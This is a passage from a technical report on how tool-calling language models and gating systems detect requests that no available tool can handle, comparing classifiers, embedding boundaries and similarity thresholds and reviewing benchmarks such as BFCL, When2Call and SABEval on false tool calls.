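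| System | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope requests caught (of 1,000) | Good requests rejected (of 4,500) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 90.7% | 364 | about 44 | under 0.1 ms |
| RoBERTa | 96.0% | 581 | about 11 | 2.4 ms |
| Claude Haiku | 89.2% | 856 | about 158 | 981 ms |

Claude Haiku caught 85.6 percent of the out-of-scope requests and RoBERTa caught 58.1 percent, but Claude Haiku also rejected about fourteen times as many good requests. If 100 of every 1,000 requests were out of scope, Claude Haiku would catch about 28 more of them than RoBERTa and reject about 29 more good requests. RoBERTa almost never rejected a good request, so a developer could probably make it catch more out-of-scope requests by lowering its rejection threshold. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much better Claude Haiku is at telling the two kinds of request apart.

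A prompted model can reject more out-of-scope requests than this and fewer in-scope ones. The language-model classifier in *Agentic Clustering* rejected 891 of the 1,000 out-of-scope requests and 96 of the 4,500 in-scope ones. It worked from descriptions of the categories, which may have helped. Some of its mistakes came from reading requests too literally. For example, it took "sorry i missed that" for an apology and rejected it, when the user wanted the assistant to repeat itself.

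The prompted model's greater drawback is its speed. Claude Haiku took about 400 times as long as RoBERTa, and one call in twenty took more than 1.8 seconds. It also requires sending every request to a server, which removes much of the benefit of running a model on the phone. A hybrid reduces both problems. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) describes a fast classifier that passes a request to an 8-billion-parameter model only when its own prediction is uncertain.

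Rodrigues and Vas also tested what happens when the list of intents changes. They divided the 150 intents between two imaginary apps and trained RoBERTa on the first app alone. It classified 96.8 percent of the first app's requests correctly but none of the second app's, because it had no outputs for the new intents. Used as a gate, it would either reject a request meant for the second app or pass it on under one of the first app's labels. Claude Haiku, given the current app's intents in its prompt, scored 94.3 percent on the first app and 93.9 percent on the second.

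A developer can add intents without retraining by embedding a few example requests for each intent and giving every new request the label of its most similar example. With five examples per intent, this method correctly labeled 64.2 percent of the requests in the CLINC150 test, which includes out-of-scope requests, compared with 89.1 percent for RoBERTa and 88.5 percent for Claude Haiku.

### A boundary around known requests

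Since no set of out-of-scope examples can cover everything that people might ask, a boundary gate instead records where the known requests lie in embedding space and rejects anything that falls outside. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026) built a version small enough for a phone in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection*. It uses MiniLM, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters, exactly as its developers released it. Setting up the gate takes three steps:

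1. MiniLM turns each training request into a vector of 384 numbers, which the gate scales to length 1.
2. A clustering algorithm splits the requests for each intent into two groups, since people can word the same wish in very different ways. The gate stores the centre of each group.
3. Each group gets a radius, equal to the average distance of its members from the centre plus λ times the standard deviation of those distances.

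The gate measures a new request's distance to every centre (a Mahalanobis distance that treats each feature separately) and divides each distance by the radius of that centre's group. It accepts the request if the smallest ratio is 1 or less. Suppose a group has an average distance of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and λ is 0.5. The radius is 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 11. A request at distance 10.5 has a ratio of 0.95 and is accepted, while one at distance 12 has a ratio of 1.09 and is rejected unless it lies within another group's radius.

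Xu and colleagues used a λ of 0.5 on CLINC150, which sets a tight boundary. If the distances follow a bell curve, about 31 percent of a group's training requests lie outside its radius, although some of them will fall inside a neighbouring group.

Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025), in *DROID*, combine a boundary with an extra class. They run each request through two encoders, one for general text and one that they first adapted to unlabelled requests of the kind an assistant receives. A small network with 1.56 million parameters then classifies the combined vectors. Its out-of-scope training examples come from two places. Some are questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The rest are artificial vectors made by mixing the vectors of two requests with different intents:

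mixed vector = θ × (first request) + (1 − θ) × (second request), with θ drawn at random between 0 and 1

Such a vector lies between two intents, and a classifier trained without these examples would still have to choose one of the two intents. At run time, DROID rejects a request if every known intent has a probability below 0.7. The small network takes little compute to train, but the phone still has to store and run both encoders.

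To test boundary methods, researchers train on some of the intents in a dataset and treat the others as out of scope. They usually report F1, the harmonic mean of recall (the share of out-of-scope requests that the gate rejects) and precision (the share of its rejections that are correct). The table gives results on CLINC150. The "reject everything" column gives the score of a gate that rejects every request, calculated from the number of test requests in Rashwan and colleagues' setup.

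| Intents known | Reject everything | Softmax threshold | MiniLM clusters | DROID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 89 | 59.3 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| 50% | 75 | 63.7 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| 75% | 58 | 63.9 | 87.1 | 92.5 |

When the gate covers only a quarter of the intents, four out of five test requests are out of scope, so a gate that rejects everything scores 89. The bottom row is the most informative for an assistant, which should be able to handle most real requests. Both methods do far better there than a softmax threshold.

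DROID and the MiniLM system differ more in how they treat in-scope requests. With three quarters of the intents known, average F1 on those intents was 93.2 for DROID, 88.4 for DA-ADB, an older boundary method, and 66.3 for the MiniLM system. Xu and colleagues attribute the MiniLM system's low score to the small language models that choose an intent after the gate accepts a request. The gate's tight radius is probably also responsible, because every in-scope request it rejects lowers the score for that intent. But when Xu and colleagues removed the gate and left rejection to the next model, out-of-scope F1 fell from 87.1 to 66.5, so the gate does contribute a lot to rejection.

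DROID's results depend heavily on the adapted encoder. One test used Banking77, a dataset of requests to a bank with 77 closely related intents. With a quarter of the intents known, replacing the adapted encoder with a general one cut the F1 on known intents from 90.8 to 65.6. The out-of-scope F1 fell less, from 95.6 to 89.8.

### A minimum similarity to the tool descriptions

A changing tool list calls for a gate that uses the tools themselves. Tool retrieval does this by comparing the request with each tool's description, and software can embed the description of a new tool as soon as someone installs it. Mudunuri, Wan and colleagues (2026) lay out the procedure in *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models*:

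1. Write a short text for each tool that gives its name, purpose, capabilities and parameters, and store the embedding of that text.
2. Embed the incoming request and compute its similarity to every tool.
3. Keep the K most similar tools.
4. Optionally, remove any tool whose similarity is below a minimum.

Only the last step can reject a request, by removing every tool so that the function-calling model must answer in text. Without that step, the model always gets K tools, and when none of them fits, they are the wrong tools it is most likely to call by mistake.

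Mudunuri and colleagues tested retrieval on 121 tools and 140 requests. With K = 3, the system retrieved at least one relevant tool for 97.1 percent of requests, in about 88 milliseconds. They don't report a value for the minimum similarity or any results from using one. Some of the requests need no tool, but all of the accuracy measures concern finding relevant tools, so the high hit rate is not evidence that the system can detect when no tool is relevant.

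A real example shows why a minimum similarity is hard to choose. In *Outcome-Aware Tool Selection for Semantic Routers*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied routers that attach tools to requests in about 5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, using the same MiniLM encoder as Xu and colleagues. One request was for the transcript of a strategy call with some executives. The right tool was BuildBetter, which answers questions about recorded meetings, but its description is mostly advertising. Its cosine similarity to the request (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) was only 0.276, while a tool for data on lobbying and stock trading by members of Congress scored 0.337. A minimum of 0.3 would therefore remove the right tool and keep the wrong one. If BuildBetter weren't installed, the request would be out of scope, but the congressional tool's score would still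 let it pass.

Chen and colleagues improve the match by using records of past requests. They move each tool's vector towards the average of the requests it served well and away from those for which the router wrongly retrieved it:

new vector = 0.7 × description + 0.3 × average good request − 0.1 × average bad request

After several rounds of this, BuildBetter's similarity rose to 0.440, while the lobbying tool's barely changed. The share of the correct tools ranked first rose from 71.6 to 83.0 percent on MetaTool, a benchmark with 199 tools, but didn't improve on a benchmark with 2,413 tools. A newly installed tool has no records, so it starts with only its description. The adjustment also changed the scores of tools that didn't fit, so a developer would have to choose the minimum again after each update. For example, an aviation tool's similarity to the transcript request rose from 0.200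 to 0.243.

Few studies have directly measured the effect of setting a minimum similarity for tools. The closest is Lee's experiment with 70 phone actions, in which a gate built on the retriever's scores had an AUROC of about 0.70 on paraphrased requests. In other kinds of retrieval, small changes to the minimum can greatly change what gets through. In *SeekerGym* (2026), a benchmark in which a model searches for passages of text, a minimum of 0.60 let through many loosely related passages. In one search about a sports car, a minimum of 0.65 left only the best passage, which scored 0.697, and a minimum of 0.70 removed that one too.

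A minimum similarity score chosen for one encoder may not work for another. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) reports that 0.71 indicates a strong match with BGE-small. With E5-small, most pairs of different items score around 0.85, and a comparable match needs about 0.92. If a developer switched from BGE-small to E5-small but kept the minimum at 0.71, the gate would accept nearly every request.

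Instead of using a fixed cutoff, a filter can look for a sudden drop in the scores. *MagicSelector* (2026) sorts the tools by score and looks for the largest gap between neighbours. It also looks for a break in how similar neighbouring tools are, and keeps the longer of the two resulting lists. This can shorten a list of tools but can't reject a request, because a sorted list always has a largest gap and at least one tool above it.

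Retrieval can also miss a tool that fits. *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (2025) found that general-purpose retrievers did poorly on a large benchmark, partly because requests and tool descriptions share few words. Some of those failures occurred because the scoring marked equivalent tools as wrong. When *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* (2026) counted them as correct, the scores of eight retrievers rose by an average of 6.5 points out of 100. This change in scoring doesn't help with rejection, since an out-of-scope request has no correct tool.

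### Requests that are close but out of scope

An extra class, a boundary and a minimum similarity all depend on embeddings, and embeddings mostly capture what a request is about. Suppose the only tool sends money to a contact, and the encoder gives these similarities (the numbers are invented):

| Request | Similarity to the money-transfer tool | Can the tool do it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Send Ana 40 euros" | 0.62 | Yes |
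| "Get my 40 euros back from the shoe shop" | 0.55 | No |
| "Settle up with Ana for dinner" | 0.41 | Yes |

The refund request mentions money, an amount and another party, so it lies close to the transfer tool. The tool can't answer it because the money has to move in the other direction, but direction makes little difference to the topic. Any minimum similarity low enough to accept the dinner request also accepts the refund. The classifier and the boundary gate have the same problem if their known requests are about transfers, because the refund's embedding lies among them.

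CLINC150 contains few cases this hard. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, checked 100 of its out-of-scope requests and found only four related to banking. They then made a harder test by removing five of the fifteen banking intents, choosing ones similar to the remaining ten. For example, asking when a bill is due became out of scope, while asking how much the bill is stayed in scope. With five training examples per intent, a RoBERTa classifier with a confidence threshold caught 97.0 percent of CLINC150's own out-of-scope requests but only 78.4 percent of the similar ones.

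Shared keywords explained only part of the confusion between similar intents. When Zhang and colleagues hid the words that confusable intents shared, the classifier still confused most of those intents. It was 84 percent confident that a question about the due date of a water bill was about the balance, even with the words "bill", "pay", "need", "know" and "due" hidden. More training data didn't solve the problem, because it also raised the classifier's confidence on similar out-of-scope requests.

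In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested distance scores on requests at several levels of difficulty. They used a language model's hidden states (its internal activity) as the embeddings and set the threshold so that the gate would reject only about 5 percent of ordinary known inputs. The table shows the share of new inputs that the gate rejected.

| Known inputs | New inputs | Should the gate reject them? | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbours |
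|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Sentences from a translation dataset | Yes | 100% | 98% |
| Travel requests | Banking requests | Yes | 92% | 67% |
| 38 banking intents | 39 other banking intents | Yes | 18% | 9% |
| 38 banking intents | The same intents, reworded | No | 100% | 73% |

The gate let through most banking requests that the service couldn't handle and rejected reworded versions of those it could. The last row may overstate the problem for real users, because a language model wrote the rewordings and may have given them a recognisable style. Even so, the distances evidently depended more on wording than on which banking task was requested.

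DROID's out-of-scope F1 of 91.2 on Banking77, with three quarters of the intents known, may overstate how well it rejects unsupported banking requests. Rashwan and colleagues added CLINC150's 1,200 out-of-scope requests to that test, and by their counts these would make up about 60 percent of its out-of-scope examples. Hardly any of them concern banking, so a gate could reject them easily and still miss many unsupported banking requests. Training on labelled examples of such requests might help, though the evidence is mixed. In Li, Wang and colleagues' Banking77 tests, a linear classifier trained with out-of-scope examples had an AUROC of 0.96 in one test and 0.45 in another.

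### Fixed and changing tool lists

A gate that checks only the request can be enough when the tools rarely change, the developer has plenty of examples and most unsupported requests are about unrelated topics. A car's voice control or a phone's built-in settings assistant might fit. In such a setting, a small trained classifier can beat a much larger model. On ATIS, a dataset of questions about flights, Rodrigues and Vas found that RoBERTa chose the right intent 95.9 percent of the time and Claude Haiku 84.1 percent. A developer who knows which near misses to expect, such as refund requests to a payment app, can make them separate intents with a fixed reply instead of a tool.

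The same approach works when a device has only some of the tools in a known catalogue. Suppose a classifier has learned 150 intents but a phone has tools for only 40 of them. The classifier can label "Will it rain in London tomorrow?" as a weather request, and ordinary code can check whether a weather tool is installed. If there isn't one, the request is rejected, even if the only installed tool is a timer. The approach fails when someone installs a tool outside the catalogue, because the classifier has no label for what the new tool does.

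A similarity gate at least takes new tools into account when tool lists grow or differ between developers. It is safest with a low minimum similarity score, so that it removes only requests far from every tool and rarely blocks a good call. The refund request will then reach the function-calling model along with the money-transfer tool. Unlike the gate, the model reads the request and the tool's full description together, so it has the information it needs to decline.

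## How tests measure whether a model declines

Most published figures on how often models decline requests that none of the offered tools can handle come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Patil, Mao and colleagues built it from functions and prompts that experts wrote or users contributed, as they describe in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (2025).

Two categories in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) contain only out-of-scope requests. The irrelevance category has 240 prompts written by the benchmark's authors, and the live irrelevance category has 884 from users. Together they make up over a fifth of the 5,106 items in version 4, according to EvalScope's *bfcl v4*, a documentation page for a testing library. The live prompts vary much more in length. The longest has more than 10,000 characters, while none in the other category exceeds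 203.

### BFCL's irrelevance prompts

A typical item in the irrelevance category pairs one question with one function. The reference answer is an empty list, which means the model should make no call.

| Question | What the function does |
|---|---|
| What are the ingredients for lasagna? | Looks up flight times between two airports |
| How many sides does a hexagon have? | Calculates the boiling point of a substance |
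| What is the current bitcoin price? | Retrieves records from a database |
| What is the root of bx + c = 0? | Finds the roots of a quadratic equation |
| What is the freezing point of water at 10 kPa? | Calculates a boiling point at a given pressure |
| How much energy does it take to warm 3 kg of water by 4 degrees? | Calculates the heat needed to warm a substance, from its specific heat |

The lasagna and hexagon mismatches are obvious. Ross and colleagues say that the tools in this category are often largely unrelated to the question, and the paper on SABEval, another benchmark, objects to randomly paired tools. But the category also contains near-miss tools, such as the quadratic solver for a linear equation and the boiling-point calculator for a freezing point.

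The label on the water question is debatable. The user didn't give the specific heat of water, but many models know it, so a call could be useful. BFCL would still mark the call wrong. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 200 results from BFCL v4, and the experts disagreed with BFCL's verdict on 40 of them. Most of the causes described in the paper involve long conversations, where the scoring compares the final state of a simulated system with a reference and can fail a model over punctuation. Irrelevance scoring makes no such comparison, so its errors are more likely to come from questionable labels.

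BFCL scores a model's output as a correct decline if the parser finds no call in it, regardless of what else the output contains. This is reasonable for the hexagon question, which the model can answer without a tool, but it also gives full credit for a made-up bitcoin price.

### Models that never call

A model that never calls a tool scores 100 percent on irrelevance detection, so the score means little without the model's accuracy on requests that need a call. BFCL measures that accuracy in other categories by comparing each call's function name and arguments with a reference.

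In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) report that Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 100 on irrelevance and 0 in every category that needs a call, because the official parser found no call in any of its answers. About 86 percent of the answers were prose, typically an explanation with the call written as Python code. The rest were calls without the required markers or with the opening marker written twice.

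The researchers then scored the same answers again with a lenient parser that accepted all of these forms.

| Phi-4-mini's score | Official parser | Lenient parser |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance detection | 100 | 87.5 |
| Correct calls, authors' prompts | 0 | 24.7 |
| Correct calls, live prompts | 0 | 39.2 |

Phi-4-mini had actually written a call on 30 of the 240 irrelevance prompts, which gives a score of 87.5. Even that score probably overstates how well it recognizes requests that no tool should answer. It wrote a call in some form on only 60 to 68 percent of the prompts that needed one, so some of its correct results on the irrelevance prompts may come from a general habit of answering in prose. An app using the official parser would have detected none of its calls, whether false or useful.

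A model can still earn points when scores are averaged, even if it never makes a working call. Kovalenko and Redchych average four BFCL scores, and under the official parser Phi-4-mini gets 25 out of 100 with no working calls. Falcon3-3B, which does call tools, gets 35.9.

Testers can avoid this artefact by matching the parser to the model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, does this, and *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) lists the parser for each model it tests. Testers may have to write their own parser for FunctionGemma. In *Inquiry regarding the evaluation setup for FunctionGemma on BFCL benchmark*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user notes that the standard BFCL code doesn't appear to support the model's call format.

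BFCL's relevance category complements the irrelevance category by testing prompts that at least one function fits, but it is very small. All the relevance scores in Kovalenko and Redchych's results are multiples of 6.25, which implies 16 prompts, so a single prompt changes the score by more than six points. The larger categories that check the whole call are a better guide to how a model behaves when a function fits.

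*ToolFailBench* (2026) has more tasks of both kinds, with 750 that need a tool and 250 that don't. It reports how often a model skips a needed tool and how often it calls one unnecessarily. But the model should be able to answer the 250 tasks directly, so a good score on them is not evidence that it can recognise a request it has no way to fulfil.

Tests need a separate irrelevance score because a model that chooses accurately among tools may still fail to recognize when none applies. The system in *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) picked the right function in 98.4 percent of 1,800 decisions on BFCL tasks, but it was right in only 52 of 100 cases when it had to judge whether any function applied. The 1,800 decisions assumed that one of the functions fit. They were also fairly easy, because the functions added to lengthen the lists were on distant topics.

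### Scores of small models

Kovalenko and Redchych's results from October 2026 include BFCL v4 scores for three small models whose calls the official parser could read. The scores are for the models as released.

| Model | Irrelevance detection | Correct calls, authors' prompts | Correct calls, live prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.8 | 88.0 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.2 | 84.2 | 74.5 |
| Falcon3-3B | 34.6 | 53.2 | 54.7 |

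Qwen3-4B made a false call on about one irrelevance prompt in nine, and Falcon3-3B on nearly two in three. Falcon3-3B was also the worst at making needed calls, so its false calls were not a side effect of being good at calling. Both Qwen models scored lower on the live irrelevance prompts, at 81.1 and 73.4. Small differences between models mean little because, with only 240 prompts, a score like Qwen3-4B's has a sampling error of about 4 points in either direction.

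FunctionGemma, with 270 million parameters, has an irrelevance score of 73.7, according to Ollama. That is close to the scores of models several times its size, but its calls are much less accurate. It got 61.6 percent right on simple requests and 25.7 percent on live requests with several functions to choose from. Its relevance score was 61.1, which suggests that it also often fails to call a function when one fits. Some of its correct declines may therefore be the same kind of luck that helped Phi-4-mini.

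Larger models don't have a clear lead over the best small ones. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, April 2026) reports average BFCL irrelevance scores of 80.2 percent for leading models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 62.5 percent for open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Qwen3-4B's 88.8 percent is well above both averages, but the comparison is rough because an average depends on which models and prompts it includes. Pooling Qwen3-4B's results on the two irrelevance categories gives about 83 percent, which is still level with the leading group.

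### When2Call's four answers

Ross and colleagues designed When2Call to find out what a model does when it doesn't call a tool. They started from live BFCL questions that one of the offered functions can serve. Mixtral 8x22B, a larger language model, picked out the questions that can't be answered without a tool, and each of these became up to three test items:

1. The original question, for which the right behaviour is a tool call.
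2. A version that leaves out one required argument, for which the model should ask a follow-up question.
3. A related question that the tool can't answer, which Mixtral wrote after reading the tool's description. Here the model should admit that it can't help.

Of the test's 3,652 items, 1,295 call for a tool, 1,062 for a follow-up question and 1,295 for an admission that the tools provided can't answer the request. The items that call for an admission are near misses by design, so they are closer to the refund request than most of BFCL's irrelevance prompts are. The test also includes 258 items with no tool list.

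Each item comes with four ready-made answers, so the model doesn't write its own. Three match these three behaviours, and the fourth answers the question directly. The test computes the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each answer, called its log-probability, and treats the answer with the highest value as the model's choice. Long texts get lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, so Ross and colleagues also report a version that divides the log-probability by the answer's length in bytes. Suppose a direct answer of 10 bytes has a log-probability of −12 and a tool call of 80 bytes has one of −32. The raw score favours the direct answer, but the values per byte are −1.2 and −0.4, so the length-adjusted score favours the call.

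The test doesn't need a parser to find calls in free text, so it avoids the problem that Phi-4-mini had on BFCL. Ross and colleagues did have to put the ready-made call into each model's preferred format, because an unfamiliar format would make the call less probable. Giving the same type of response to every item also scores much lower than it can on BFCL's irrelevance prompts. A model that always called a tool would be right on about 35 percent of the items, as would one that always replied that it couldn't help.

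The method's weakness is that a model might rate Mixtral's polite admission above the other three given answers and still begin with a call when it generates freely. For models whose probabilities aren't public, Ross and colleagues offer a 300-item version in which another language model classifies what the tested model wrote. This is closer to real use, but the scores depend on the judging model.

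The eight existing models tested, all from 2024, had length-adjusted accuracies between 43 and 51 percent. Most rarely chose the option admitting that they could not answer. Even when the prompt listed no tools, Llama 3.2 3B chose the option that called one 52 percent of the time, and Qwen 2.5 3B did so 23 percent of the time.

### Removing or weakening the right tool

A test can also make an answerable request unanswerable by changing the tools. MetaTool, the source of the 199 tools in the router experiment, has a task that removes the correct tool from the list and tests whether the model responds that none of the others fits. RelyToolBench has one set of tasks with tools that don't match the request and another with requests that lack required details, so it covers two of When2Call's situations. ToolBeHonest, as Kovalenko and Redchych describe it, makes tasks unsolvable either by removing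 a needed tool or by offering one that lacks the functionality the task requires.

Removing the tool a request needs keeps the request's wording natural, but the item's difficulty depends on which tools remain. If only unrelated tools remain, the model can decline just by noticing that their topics don't match the request. If a near-duplicate of the removed tool remains, it may handle the request, and the test will count a useful call as an error. Retrieval benchmarks had the same problem with equivalent tools.

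Tests with weakened tools measure something different, because the model has to compare what the tool can do with what the user wants. Kovalenko and Redchych found that training a model to decline when a tool was missing didn't help it on BFCL's irrelevance prompts, where a function with a plausible name is always present. A good score on one kind of test is therefore weak evidence about the other. Ross and colleagues note that ToolBeHonest measures invented tools only indirectly, through the model's judgment of whether a task is solvable, and a model that judges a task correctly when asked might still make a call in an ordinary conversation.

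BFCL v4 also withholds tools within longer conversations. *PROOF-Gen* (2026) reports results on 60 such tasks for two small models as released. Google's Gemma 4 E4B completed none of them, and Qwen3-4B, which scored 88.8 on single irrelevance prompts, completed 11.7 percent. The scoring requires particular calls at each turn, so a model can respond correctly to a missing function and still fail the task through a mistake elsewhere. The figures therefore don't measure how often the models declined, but they suggest that a high score on single prompts is a poor guide to how a model will perform when a tool is missing partway through a conversation.

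### Model size

Ross and colleagues tested two model families at three sizes each, on their own benchmark, When2Call, and on version 2 of BFCL's live prompts. All scores are percentages, and the When2Call column gives length-adjusted accuracy.

| Model | BFCL, correct calls | BFCL, irrelevance detection | When2Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37.6 | 46.6 | 46.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
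| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.3 | 36.5 | 46.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 54.8 | 53.1 | 48.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.1 | 51.4 | 50.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 69.3 | 61.1 | 49.2 |

In both the Llama and Qwen families, larger models made more correct calls but didn't consistently get better at declining. Llama's irrelevance score fell by 10 points between the smallest model and the largest, while Qwen's dipped slightly and then rose. When2Call accuracy hardly changed with size in either family. Ross and colleagues suspect that differences in training data between the sizes explain this.

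Newer results also suggest that training matters more than size. Qwen3-1.7B's irrelevance score is more than twice that of the larger Falcon3-3B. The 8-billion-parameter *Apertus 1.5* scored nearly twice as high on irrelevance as its predecessor after a change to its training data.

Calls to tools that don't exist follow no simple trend with model size either. In *Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent...*, Akash and Gupta tested six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The share of calls that named a tool not on the list was zero for the smallest model, rose to 1.87 percent at 14 billion parameters and returned to zero at 32 billion. Ordinary validation catches invented names but not false calls to real tools. A developer can't predict the rate of those false calls from a model's size and has to measure it on the model itself, preferably with near-miss requests for the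 app's own tools and enough ordinary requests to reveal a model that has stopped calling tools.

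## Why language models call tools that do not fit

A false call usually begins with a single token. After reading the tool list and the request, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. One token starts a function call, while others, such as "I" or "The", start a text reply. Whether the model makes a false call depends on how these tokens' probabilities compare and whether the surrounding software allows a text reply.

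### The choice between a call and a text reply

In *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) list the tokens that five models use to start a reply. The three Qwen3 models start a tool call with a special marker, while ToolACE-2.5 and Watt-Tool, both fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B, start one with a square bracket. When the Qwen3 models decline to call a tool, more than 98 percent of their replies start with "The", "I", "None" or "It".

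Suppose a model is choosing the first token of its response and gives the call marker a probability of 0.40, "I" 0.35 and "The" 0.25. Software that always takes the most probable token will make the call, even though a text reply is more likely overall (0.60 to 0.40), because the text replies split their probability between two opening words. Software that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities would make the call 40 percent of the time.

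Liu and colleagues measure how close the decision is by subtracting the log-probability of the most likely refusal token from that of the call token. Here that gives log 0.40 − log 0.35 = 0.13, and any positive value means that the call token is more likely than every refusal token. The softmax denominator cancels, so the result is the difference between the two tokens' logits.

Because the marker comes first, the model has settled on making a call before it writes any tool's name.

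### Settings that force a call

Developers can remove the option of replying in text. OpenAI's default setting, "auto", lets the model make any number of calls, including none. The "required" setting forces at least one call, and a developer can also force a call to a specific function. Google Cloud's *Class Mode (2.7.0)* describes a similar setting, ANY, which limits the model to function calls.

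Providers force tool calls in different ways. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the API writes the start of the model's reply so that a tool call has to follow. vLLM, a program for running open models, uses constrained decoding, which at each step sets the probability of every token that would break the required format to zero and scales up the rest to total 1. If the call marker had a probability of 0.02 and text replies had 0.98, the marker now has 1.0. The output doesn't show that the model would almost certainly not have called a tool. vLLM's *Tool Calling* says developers are guaranteed "a validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one".

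In an example from LangChain's *How to force tool calling behavior*, a model with arithmetic tools received the question "What day is today?" It was required to call a tool, so it called the addition tool with 2 and 3, neither of which was in the question.

A developer can get well-formed calls without forcing the model to call a tool. Under "auto", vLLM can restrict the arguments to the tool's declared format and still let the model reply in text. The developer can also limit the output to the tool names plus the word "None", which lets the model decline but has a drawback.

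Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, measured it on three Qwen3 models with 200 pairs of test items from MetaTool. The two items in a pair share a request and each list ten tools, but only one list includes a tool that fits. The prompt told the models to answer "None" when no tool applied. The table gives the English results in percent. Some of the figures for free output come from adding up the differences Lee reports.

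| Model | Correct declines, free output | Correct declines, names or "None" only | Right tool, free output | Right tool, names or "None" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.0 | 35.5 | 26.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 77.0 | 50.5 | 33.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.0 | 48.2 | 12.9 | 72.5 |

The restriction made all three models better at choosing tools and worse at declining, although "None" was always available. (Qwen3-4B's 12.9 percent is probably an artefact of long answers, because the scoring rejected any answer that named two tools. Stopping the model after one line raised the figure to 66.6 percent without any restriction on names.)

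Renormalisation can produce this effect. Suppose a model would begin 70 percent of its replies with phrases such as "There is no suitable tool", 18 percent with a tool's name and 12 percent with "None", so that it would decline 82 percent of the time. If only names and "None" are allowed, the tool's share becomes 0.18 / 0.30, or 60 percent, and the model names a tool. In an exploratory analysis, Lee found that the amount of discarded probability strongly predicted the harm to an item above about 0.48, but not below that. The amount discarded did not explain why the results differed between English and Korean.

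In Korean, the smallest model's rate of correct declines was almost the same with free output (64.0 percent) as with restricted output (63.5 percent), because two effects nearly cancelled out. Cutting the answer off after one line lowered the rate by 20 points, and limiting the vocabulary then raised it by 19.5. The vocabulary limit helped largely by making answers readable. Across the whole experiment, it turned 698 declines from wrong to right, and 545 of those had previously contained no readable answer.

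Decoding rules can also prevent calls. In a test described in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), every open model called a tool whenever it needed outside information, but none made a valid call once the developers required the output to follow a fixed data format. Lee traces this to a rule in the format that forbids the angle bracket that starts Qwen-style calls. Developers should therefore check what the decoding software allows before attributing too many or too few calls to the model.

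### When a request's details fit the wrong tool

Even with free output, models make false calls. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether *Spider-Man: Miles Morales* is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store. The only available tool checks the prices of Nintendo Switch games. The model calls it even though it can't answer the question. The request supplies a value for each of the tool's two parameters, a game title and a region.

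Liu and colleagues call such a fit structural alignment: each detail in the request matches one parameter of the tool, with nothing left over on either side. Their hypothesis is that models treat this fit as a reason to call, even when the tool does the wrong thing. They named the tendency structural alignment bias and built a dataset, SABEval, to measure it:

1. They took tools from BFCL and another benchmark, ACEBench, and replaced the specific thing that each tool deals with by a placeholder. A tool for basketball players, for instance, becomes a template for athletes of any kind.
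2. They filled each placeholder with alternatives that exclude one another, such as PlayStation and Nintendo Switch. The resulting sibling tools have identical parameters.
3. GPT-4o, a large language model, wrote requests for each tool that mention its subject and give a value for every parameter.
4. They paired each request with a sibling of the tool it was written for.

The result is 5,050 pairs from 101 templates. No request has a tool that can serve it, so every call is a false call. Liu and colleagues counted a call whenever the call token was the most probable first token. They also read the full outputs on the basic dataset and found no calls to tools that weren't offered.

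For comparison, they paired the requests with randomly chosen tools. They also made versions of SABEval in which each tool has up to four extra parameters and each request supplies the matching details. The table gives false-call rates in percent.

| Model | Random tool | Sibling tool | Sibling tool, four extra parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.16 | 40.0 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.04 | 34.3 | 83.1 |
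| Qwen3-14B | 0.04 | 41.9 | 90.4 |
| ToolACE-2.5 (8B) | 0.12 | 40.7 | 71.5 |
| Watt-Tool (8B) | 0.00 | 10.5 | 40.0 |

With a random tool, the models made false calls on at most 0.16 percent of requests. With a sibling tool, they did so on up to 41.9 percent, and with four extra parameters, 90.4 percent. Testing with random tools therefore makes these models look far better at declining than they are when a near-miss tool is on the list.

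The first two columns don't isolate the effect of the parameters, because a Nintendo tool is closer to a PlayStation question in topic as well as in structure. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues kept the request and the tool's purpose fixed and changed a single parameter. For example, they might replace "region" with a setting for whether to include downloadable extras, remove "region", or keep it and add the new setting. This experiment used the version of SABEval with one extra parameter.

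| Tool's parameters | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All match the request | 60.4% | 53.4% | 60.4% |
| One added | 52.9% | 46.2% | 50.2% |
| One removed | 33.8% | 26.1% | 35.3% |
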